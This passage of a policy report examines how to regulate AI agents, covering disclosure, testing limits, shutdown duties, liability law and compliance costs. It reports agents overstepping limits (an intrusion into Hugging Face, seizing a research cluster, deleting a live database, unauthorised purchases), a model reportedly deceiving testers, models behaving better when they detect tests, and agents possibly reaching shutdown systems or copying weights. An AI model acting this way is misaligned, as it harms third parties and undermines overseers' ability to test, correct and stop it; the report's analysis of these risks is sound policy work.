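Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has argued for compulsory disclosure. In a 2024 essay in *Time*, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability. They also wanted companies to publish the goals they train their models to follow and their reasons for believing the models are safe. Outside experts could then challenge those reasons before a release, and a government agency would not have to employ all those experts.

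Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on how far AI is automating their research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The figures would go to the government rather than the public, so they would reveal less to competitors.

Disclosure is cheaper than stationing evaluators at every developer, and it would have covered a model like OpenAI's prototype. However, it relies on the company to notice a problem and describe it honestly. Embedded evaluators could check those descriptions against the company's records, so the two proposals would work better together.

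### What tests can miss

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2025, Needham, Hobbhahn and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human participants. The result shows that the model could often recognise a test, but does not show that it changed its behaviour. Regulators should still worry, because a model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass and then cause harm after release.

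Models can also mistake real systems for tests. Mythos 5 took the real internet for a simulation and published a malicious software package. More realistic tests are harder for a model to tell from ordinary work, but a model that has seen many of them might more readily assume that a real system is another test. Testers can rely less on fooling the model by studying its internal activity or monitoring it after release.

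Tests can also miss rare behaviour. In Anthropic's review of its own tests, about one run in 23,500 involved an intrusion. If runs were independent and the rate stayed the same, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of finding at least one intrusion, while a million customer runs a day would produce about 40. Customers' agents have different tasks and safeguards, so the real rate could be far lower, but 1,000 runs without an intrusion would provide little evidence of what it is.

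Testing one agent at a time can also miss what a group will do. Some of OpenAI's agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue the attack on Hugging Face. A tester could run several hundred agents together, but could not try every combination of tasks, tools and messages. Agents built on different developers' models may also interact in systems that no single company has tested.

Testing is still useful because a failure is much more informative than a pass. A regulator can reasonably stop a model that tries to deceive its testers, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, but should not treat a pass as proof of safety. Monitoring has to continue after approval, and the developer needs a way to intervene if it finds a problem.

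### What a shutdown duty can achieve

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from operating, cut off users' access and suspend risky accounts. Homeland Security could order measures proportionate to the threat, from limiting a model's capabilities to shutting it down. Developers that disobeyed an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The act would also require developers to preserve evidence, including the model's weights, so investigators could work out what happened.

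A shutdown works best when the model runs only on computers controlled by the developer or its cloud provider. The agent's other software may run elsewhere, as it did in the gym case, where OpenClaw used Anthropic's Claude as its model. If Anthropic had cut off access to Claude, the agent would have stopped until its user connected it to another model. A developer can cut off access for one dangerous account or for all its customers at once.

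A shutdown order also has to arrive in time. OpenAI stopped its tests on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. By then, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They might have been able to reach a shutdown system connected to that cluster, so developers need to keep shutdown controls on separate systems and test them before an emergency.

Stopping a model does not undo what its agents have already done. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems, and stopping the model would not have removed it. Stolen passwords also keep working until someone changes them. A useful shutdown requirement would therefore oblige a company to find and warn those affected as well as turn off the model.

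Once copies of a model are running on other people's computers, its developer can no longer shut them down. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own machines because the model's weights were public. This helped the company investigate the attack, but a criminal could run the model the same way and ignore a shutdown order. A developer would also be unable to shut down copies if thieves stole the weights or an agent copied them to an outside computer. Authorities could order cloud companies to stop these copies, but they would have to find each one and might need help from foreign governments. For models that developers keep private, protecting the weights from theft does more to keep shutdown possible than any order issued after copies have spread.

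## Liability for harm caused by agents

A shutdown order can stop an agent, but liability law decides who pays for the damage it has already done. Liability can also prevent harm, because companies that expect to pay for accidents have a financial reason to avoid them. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. But American courts developed those laws for people and ordinary products, and victims of AI agents may struggle to use them.

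### How the prospect of paying changes conduct

Suppose a developer's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss to third parties. The expected loss is $5 million a year. Better monitoring would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 2%, which would lower the expected loss to $2 million. The monitoring would prevent $3 million of expected harm for $2 million, so it is worth buying.

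If monitoring costs $2 million and prevents $3 million in expected harm, a company that always pays for the harm it causes will buy it, because it comes out $1 million ahead. If victims can trace the harm and win compensation only half the time, the company expects to save only $1.5 million, so it won't buy the monitoring.

With these figures, the company takes the precaution only if it expects to pay in more than two-thirds of cases. A legislature could raise that share by making claims easier to prove, and courts could award more than the victim lost. If the company paid half the time, doubling the damages would restore its full incentive to take the precaution, but American courts usually reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than carelessness.

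### What a victim must prove

To prove **negligence**, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) points out that the harm must often have been foreseeable too, and that courts have no clear industry standards for judging how carefully a company built an agent.

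An agent chooses its own steps, so its developer can argue that nobody could have predicted what it did. That argument weakens as incidents accumulate. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju made the same point to Johnson about the CFAA, but it is stronger in a negligence claim, which doesn't require proof of intent.

Victims may be able to prove fault without explaining how the model works. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior compares agents to a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from the event alone. The inference is easier when an agent breaks into a server than when it makes a poor purchase that a careful person might also have made.

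Many American courts also reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. A victim therefore has a stronger claim if an agent damages their computers than if they only lose a business opportunity.

Users may also recover nothing if they share the blame. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, after the reporter had logged it into his grocery account. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Another 33 states bar claims once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. These rules matter less to third parties, who usually had no control over the agent, though a developer might accuse a hacked company of poor security.

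In a product liability claim, the victim must usually prove that the product was defective when it left the maker's control and that the defect caused the harm. In many states, a claim that the design was defective also requires proof of a reasonable, safer alternative. Haykel notes that American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service rather than a product. Even if a court treats an agent as a product, one bad action may not prove a defect, because the agent might respond differently to the same prompt next time.

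Cases about self-driving technology offer a partial guide to liability for agents. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a US jury for the first time found Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot. Makers had avoided liability in most earlier cases, often because a human driver should have intervened. Many agents run without human supervision, so their makers have less opportunity to use that defense.

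Product liability generally depends on a company having sold or distributed the product, so it would be a poor fit for the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

An employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. The victim has to prove the employment relationship, the wrong and its connection to the job. If courts treated AI agents as employees, OpenAI would have had difficulty avoiding liability to Hugging Face, because its agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a test OpenAI had set them.

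American law treats a computer program as a tool, so the program cannot itself commit a wrong that an employer would be liable for. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies the law on principals and their agents to AI, and describes this approach as still in its early days.

Courts elsewhere have held companies liable for what their AI systems tell people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false advice about bereavement fares. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the information themselves. Both cases concerned statements a company made to the public, so they offer limited help to the victim of an intrusion that the company tried to prevent.

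Under **strict liability**, a person must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. Law professor Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. To use this rule, a victim must show that the activity was uncommon, that it created a large risk even when people took reasonable care, and that this risk caused the harm.

Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Testing agents' hacking skills with safeguards switched off presents a stronger case for strict liability than running a household assistant. Even then, OpenAI's estimate that better monitoring would have caught the July attack early could hurt a strict liability claim, because it suggests that reasonable care would have controlled the risk, which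 is what a victim suing for negligence wants to prove.

Stanciuc relays Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. That is a real danger when a careful company's agent does something new. The concern is less persuasive for the July intrusion, because OpenAI had received warnings. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes the gaps in liability as greatest for model developers.

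### Dividing responsibility for one accident

Suppose a landlord uses another company's software to run an AI agent that controls the heating in an apartment building. One January, the caretaker tells the agent to halve the heating bill. The agent switches the boilers off during a frost, the pipes burst, and water causes $100,000 of damage to the shop next door.

| Party | What it could have done | Its argument against paying |
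|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Tested for harmful shortcuts and warned customers about them | It did not know that anyone would connect the model to boilers |
| Landlord, as deployer | Set a minimum temperature or required approval to switch off the heat | It relied on the developer and the software supplier |
| Supplier of the heating software | Blocked shutdowns in freezing weather | The software correctly carried out a valid command |
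| Caretaker, as user | Given a clearer instruction and checked the result | He asked for a lower bill, not a shutdown |

A court might put 50% of the blame on the landlord, 30% on the supplier and 20% on the developer. The landlord would also be liable for the caretaker's conduct, as the caretaker's employer. New evidence could change those shares. For example, the developer's share should rise if it had seen the model take similar shortcuts in tests and told nobody.

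If the supplier is bankrupt, the shopkeeper recovers $70,000 in states where each defendant pays only its own share. Other states let her collect the full $100,000 from the landlord, who can then try to recover part of it from the developer.

Haykel favours placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and thinks this will often be the developer, which controls the model's design and training. In this example, however, the landlord or the supplier could have prevented the flood with a single setting. If the developer always had to pay, the landlord and the supplier would have too little reason to use that setting.

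### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025 (Stone, 2025, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*). The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which has not become law, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about its product. The developer would be strictly liable for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken "all possible care".

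Several of the bill's provisions suit agents well. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could not avoid liability by saying it never intended them. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. Victims could claim for financial loss as well as injury and property damage, and developers could not use contracts to waive victims' rights. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

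The bill is less useful for harm caused by AI that a developer uses internally. It covers companies that build AI for themselves, but a claimant alleging a defective design would have to prove that a safer alternative was available when the developer sold or distributed the product. OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed its prototype. It is also unclear whether a company such as Hugging Face could sue. The bill defines claimants to include companies, but its section on who may bring a case lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

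Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The landlord in the flood did neither. He could have the court dismiss him from the shopkeeper's federal case if the developer was a party and could pay. He might still be liable under state negligence law.

If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could be liable in its place. An American business might therefore have to pay for defects in a foreign open-weight model that it ran but did not train. This would help victims and give businesses a reason to choose developers that can pay for the harm they cause.

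### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to cover hacking by agents. It is unclear whether they have formally introduced the bill. Graham reported on 1 October 2026 that they had, but LaCasse wrote a day later of "plans" to do so. Hawley's news release, as carried by Targeted News Service, announces the legislation, but its opening lines don't show whether it has been introduced.

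*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes when the bill would impose liability. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

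These tests would fill much of the gap in the CFAA, because a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability, so a case about what happened in July would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The phrase "should have known" is unusually broad for a serious crime and could expose a developer to prosecution for an honest mistake. Roll Call describes Hawley's aim more narrowly, as punishing "reckless" design and deployment, and recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. How far criminal liability extends will depend on the final wording. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the shopkeeper.

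### Ohm's proposals and the CLAIM Act

According to LaCasse, Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to an agent's cyberattack, in addition to the right for consumers to sue that he suggested at the Senate hearing.

Limiting strict liability to physical injury would reserve it for the most serious cases, such as an agent disabling a hospital's systems. Hugging Face could not have relied on it because nobody was physically injured. Under Ohm's plan, the company's best option would have been the new right to sue, but only if Congress extended that right to companies and removed the requirement to prove intent.

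Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). As Stanciuc describes the draft, developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

### The EU product liability directive

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

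Under the directive, the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and it is likely to exist. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its cybersecurity and its ability to learn after release.

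The directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. If the flood had happened in Europe, a family could have claimed for ruined furniture, but the shopkeeper could not have claimed for stock she used only in her business. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, such as a payment that a hijacked assistant makes to a fraudster.

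A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for agents whose failures surprise their makers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to bring, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Immunity in return for audits

Haykel examines two proposals from 2025 that would reduce liability for companies that accept outside scrutiny. California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general authorise private bodies to audit and certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors made by AI systems that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use, if the developers published detailed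 information about those systems.

Supporters of immunity argue that companies will be more open if candour does not expose them to lawsuits. An audit can also find a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas a court can act only afterwards. This is the best case for immunity, and it would be persuasive if auditors could reliably tell safe agents from dangerous ones.

Haykel doubts that audits and private certification can be relied on yet. OpenAI had cleared its Operator agent for limited release, with safeguards against unauthorised purchases, before the agent bought eggs without permission. Audits can go out of date within weeks, and private certifiers may compete to be lenient because they need paying customers. Careless developers could also decline to take part in certification.

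He suggests narrower protection, such as a cap on damages. Another option would give developers immunity from claims by their customers but not by third parties. Customers can negotiate a lower price or choose another supplier, but third parties such as the shopkeeper in the flood cannot.

### Compensation without proving fault

A compensation fund could pay victims without anyone having to establish who was to blame. Twelve American states have no-fault car insurance, and a federal programme has paid more than $4 billion for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow trial for agents, perhaps covering unauthorised payments above a minimum amount. A fund could help people who know that an agent harmed them but can't find out whose it was.

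The main drawback is weaker deterrence. Suppose the company in the earlier example shared all losses equally with nine other developers through a fund. The $2 million monitoring would still prevent $3 million of expected harm, but it would save the company only $300,000 in contributions, so the company would have little financial reason to buy it. If joining were voluntary, the safest companies might also leave to avoid paying for the others.

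The American fund for oil spills can pay victims when the polluter does not, then recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for agents could compensate people quickly and still make developers and deployers pay when investigators identified them.

### Insurance and companies too poor to pay

Liability has little effect on a company that cannot afford the damages. Suppose the developer in the first example has only $20 million in assets. Even if it is always caught, it can lose no more than that, so cutting the chance of disaster from 5% to 2% reduces its expected loss by only $600,000. It will not spend $2 million on monitoring, although a richer company would. Many firms that build agents on other companies' models are small enough for this to matter.

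Compulsory insurance could make money available for victims and restore some of the incentive to take precautions. Before adding its own costs and profit, an insurer covering the full $100 million would charge about $5 million a year without the monitoring and $2 million with it, a discount larger than the cost of the monitoring.

Insurance gives companies a reason to spend on safety only if the insurer can tell which ones are careful and charge them lower premiums. Douglas writes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that insurers face difficult questions about foreseeability and causation when models fail in unpredictable ways. Haykel identifies a shortage of data for estimating the cost of agents' mistakes. Compulsory incident reports could supply some of this data.

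### Harm too large for the courts

No company could compensate everyone harmed by a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and the courts might not be working afterwards. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that existing tort law is too weak to deter very large harms but disputes that this is an inherent limit. He proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of catastrophe. For example, a type of failure might usually cause $1 million of damage but, one time in 1,000, cause $1 trillion, which no company could pay. A court could add about $1 billion to the damages in each ordinary case, so the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still could.

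To calculate the extra damages, judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. Lowering that estimate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would cut the extra damages from $1 billion to $10 million. A legislature might be better placed to set the amount, though it would face the same uncertainty.

Liability is also a weak constraint on governments. Weil (2024) points out in *The Limits of Liability* that the law often shields governments from claims, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of paying damages. If a government took over the leading developers, lawsuits would do little to make those developers careful.

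Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before it causes harm, and the AI LEAD Act would allow such orders. But someone has to know about the danger and ask a court to act. On 7 July, when OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the future victim did not know that the agents existed.

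## The cost of regulation to innovation and competition

A company that pays for audits, monitoring or insurance has less to spend on its products, and one that must wait for approval earns nothing from a finished model while it waits. Opponents of new AI rules argue that these costs fall hardest on small firms, that rules go out of date within months, that delay keeps useful technology from people who need it, and that strict rules give China the lead. Economists have measured similar effects on small firms from European privacy law, but opponents often make the other three claims without figures.

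### Small firms

In the December executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump argued that differing state laws make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". OpenAI had made a similar point that year in a letter to Governor Newsom that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

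A fixed cost weighs more on a small company. One estimate puts the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to €400,000 for some types of system. That would be a fifth of the funding of a start-up that has raised €2 million, but only 0.004% of the revenue of a company that earns €10 billion a year.

There appears to be no public estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer, so the closest substitutes are cost estimates for other rules. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, discusses two official US estimates. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two for the EU AI Act, and the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated the cost of a proposed state commission to oversee frontier companies.

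| Rule | Who would have to comply | Estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's draft rules on privacy, automated decisions and cybersecurity audits | Up to 52,326 businesses | About $3.4 billion in the first year, including $2.0 billion for the audits | Rinehart |
| Federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden | At most 15 companies with advanced models or large computing clusters | 5,000 hours of work a year in total | Rinehart |
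| EU AI Act | Companies that build AI systems | Up to 17% of a system's total cost, or up to €400,000 for some types | *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* |
| Proposed California commission | Certain frontier companies | Tens of millions of dollars a year for the state, mostly recovered through fees and penalties | California Legislative Analyst's Office |

The California total is large mainly because the rules would reach tens of thousands of ordinary businesses. The federal reporting rule would have taken each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year, or about $33,500 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for a lawyer. Industry groups called the official figure much too low, and one executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year. Even the executive's estimate is less than 0.2% of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as a large developer under SB 53.

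Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a review of 200 estimates by federal auditors, who found one as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high. He instead asked three chatbots how long the federal rule would take a company, and got answers ranging from 280 to 1,140 hours. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) also uses language models, to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Neither exercise measured what any company had spent.

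Securing a model is likely to cost much more than reporting on it. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The best measurements concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law enforced since May 2018. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare Europe with the United States, data-heavy industries with others, and the periods before and after the law. This helps separate the law's effect from a general slump in Europe or in data businesses. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

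An earlier version of the study, which NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises, covered 97,717 deals. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Ventures raising money for the first time lost more than established ones. But deals by European investors did not fall significantly, and the decline in American investment eased over time. American investors also joined more deals alongside European partners, so part of the change was in how they invested.

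The GDPR may have strengthened large companies too. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study in which websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect, while concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Facebook and Google were among the main beneficiaries. The economist Garrett Johnson's review of the research, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), found that most studies recorded harm to firms, though some also recorded improvements in privacy. Johnson warned that it is hard to find a suitable control group for a law that affects so many companies.

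These findings apply better to broad laws than to laws aimed at frontier developers. The GDPR applies to companies of almost any size that handle Europeans' personal data. By contrast, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as targeting the largest AI companies. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model has no duties under SB 53.

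Exempting small firms from deployers' security duties is harder to justify, because a company with ten employees can give an agent access to thousands of customers' bank details. Those customers need the same protection as a large company's customers.

### Rules that go out of date

When Newsom vetoed California's earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. His concern is reasonable, because a law written for chatbots might have required a filter on every answer, which would not stop an agent from deleting files without producing an answer.

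Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying a result and leaving the method to companies. For instance, a law might require that a hijacked agent be unable to send a customer's money to a new payee without the customer's approval. A company could meet that requirement with a confirmation screen, a restriction in the payment system, or a method not yet invented.

A small firm may prefer following a checklist to paying a lawyer to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. A law can specify the required result and also let companies rely on a technical standard to achieve it, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. This approach depends on the standards being ready in time, and the EU's were late.

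SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, which they can update without a new law. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the California Department of Technology must also assess the law every year and recommend updates. A recommended update, such as a change to an outdated threshold, takes effect only if the legislature adopts it.

Software could make frequent rule changes cheaper to follow. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes AI systems that would test other systems, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that manual compliance may never be fast enough for future AI, whatever companies spend on it. If such tools work, estimates based on hours of human labour will overstate future compliance costs. Companies would still need people to check the results, because agents can falsify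 records.

### Delay and defensive security

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has supported mandatory disclosure, called a 2025 bill that would require government approval "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* quotes him and argues that developers would have to spend time and resources "bubble-wrapping their tools", but it does not estimate the loss.

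Delaying the release of a model can be costly when the model helps people defend against hacking. Suppose a new model would prevent $50 million of hacking losses each month. A three-month review before release would then cost $150 million. If an unsafe release could cause $3 billion of damage, the review would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of that damage by more than five percentage points. A regulator could reduce the cost of the delay by letting hospitals and security companies use the model during the review.

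The safety filters that hindered Hugging Face's investigators support part of the objection. Developers chose those filters themselves, but a law that broadly restricted models' hacking abilities could obstruct defenders in the same way.

Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood reply in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* that poor security is already delaying the use of agents. Their paper comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's AI agenda. They cite CAISI's statement that security concerns in government agencies "hinder adoption today". They also describe how an agent at the start-up Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite instructions not to, and how a safety director at Meta had to run to her computer to stop an agent deleting her email.

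Crovitz and colleagues propose that Congress impose minimum security standards on all large AI developers within months of passing a law. For organisations that deploy agents, they prefer voluntary guidance, perhaps with free open-source security tools, which would help small firms. They show that some institutions hesitate to adopt agents because of security concerns, but not how many more would adopt them if standards improved. They also concede that paying people to approve agents' actions can be prohibitively expensive, so a badly designed security rule could slow adoption.

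*Why we shouldn't regulate AI into submission* (Rivera, 2026) opposes new regulation but recommends many of the same controls, including separate identities, narrow access, records and human approval for large payments. Rivera thinks small businesses could start with these "without hiring an army of compliance officers". He cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organisations said agents had exceeded their permissions and 47% reported an agent-related security incident in the previous year.

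If Rivera is right that the basic controls are cheap, cost is a weak reason not to require them. He has a better argument against requiring government permission for releases, a requirement that Trump's June 2026 order on AI security also rejected. A law could require the controls without requiring permission for releases.

### The race with China

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reports that Trump argues state regulation is too risky while the United States is competing with China for AI superiority. His December order describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. The order gives no figures for how much any state law has slowed an American developer.

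How much a rule would reduce a company's lead depends on whether it delays development or only release. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, and a government review adds two months to each release. If the company can develop its next model during the review, its lead in released products falls to four months and stays there. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next model, the lead disappears after three releases. A reporting requirement would not delay development or release unless it took researchers away from their work.

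China also regulates AI, for example by requiring security assessments of some AI services offered to the public. This weakens the claim that any American rule gives China an advantage, though a strict American approval system could still be slower than China's.

The United States could lose its lead in AI much faster through weak security than through pre-release review. Crovitz and colleagues point to the 2026 conviction of a Google researcher who had taken American AI technology to China, and to a Chinese espionage group's attempts to infiltrate OpenAI. A rival that stole a finished model would not have to spend months developing its own. Even people who oppose pre-release approval therefore have a reason to require developers to protect their models if they are concerned about China.

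### Large companies that ask for rules

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He said new developers would need "teams, technology, internal policies, committees to review them", all of which slow development. His company could gain customers from such rules, so his criticism runs against his commercial interest.

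In its 2025 letter, OpenAI accepted that large firms bear compliance costs more easily, which supports his view. Markets became more concentrated after the GDPR, so a broad law can have this effect even if no company planned it. OpenAI had another commercial reason to ask, since it was already paying for stronger safeguards and would benefit if its competitors had to do the same.

The charge is less convincing while SB 53's thresholds remain, because the developers most affected would be OpenAI's largest rivals, which can also afford the safeguards. Kimura is partly concerned that the requirements would eventually reach more companies, but a legislature could prevent that by keeping small developers exempt. A company's motive is a reason to examine the wording of its proposal closely, but the safeguards could still prevent another intrusion.

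### State laws and federal pre-emption

Trump's December order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state regimes. The president cannot repeal state laws by himself. Federal law overrides them when Congress passes a statute that does so, or when an agency acts under powers Congress has given it. The order therefore worked indirectly:

- The Attorney General was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
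- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and deny some broadband funding to the states that had them.
- Two federal agencies were to consider how federal rules might displace state ones.
- Trump's advisers were to draft legislation that overrode conflicting state laws, but spared those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

The Commerce Department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In April, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's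 guarantee of equal protection, an argument with little bearing on safety laws such as SB 53.

In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

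States continued to pursue AI legislation despite the order. ABC News reported in June that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Illinois passed its frontier AI law with almost unanimous support.

Proposals in Congress have moved towards the states' position. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have blocked only new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), also from July, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it would override too many state laws.

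On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. If Congress required companies to report incidents within five days, that deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If federal law instead set a ceiling, New York could not require reports in less than five days.

The patchwork of state laws is a smaller problem for frontier developers than Trump's order suggests. CSIS found that state frontier laws and bills share core priorities. A developer that prepares for New York's reporting deadlines can also meet California's, although JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* highlights the difference between them. Small firms are more likely to face varied state rules on hiring software or chatbots for children. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preserved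 state rules for deployers and users, so it offered little relief to the start-ups that Trump cited as a reason for pre-emption.

By the end of November, none of the federal efforts had produced a statute overriding state AI laws. In January 2027, the question passes to a Democratic-controlled House of Representatives. Floor pre-emption would give states more freedom but could also lead to lawsuits. A state law might cover many more incidents than the federal one but allow more time to report them, and a court would have to decide which law was more protective.

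## Whether the rules can be enforced

To enforce a federal or state rule on AI agents, an enforcer must notice that something has happened, trace it to an agent and its operator, obtain the logs, show that someone broke a duty, and impose a remedy that works. This is easiest when the operator is a large company with domestic records and assets, and much harder when someone abroad runs an agent on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

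Suppose a family owns a small hotel in Maine. A travel reseller in another country runs an agent on an open-weight model, using computers it rents in a third country. The reseller tells the agent to find cheap rooms for a holiday weekend. The agent exploits a flaw in the hotel's booking system, cancels 30 guests' reservations and books their rooms for the reseller's customers at the lowest rate. The hotel loses $40,000 and complains to the state attorney general.

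If the attorney general's office has an 80% chance of completing each of the five steps once it has completed the earlier ones, it will win about a third of such cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The developer in the earlier liability example would buy better monitoring only if it expected to pay in more than two-thirds of cases, which would require the office to succeed at each step more than 92% of the time.

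### Noticing the harm

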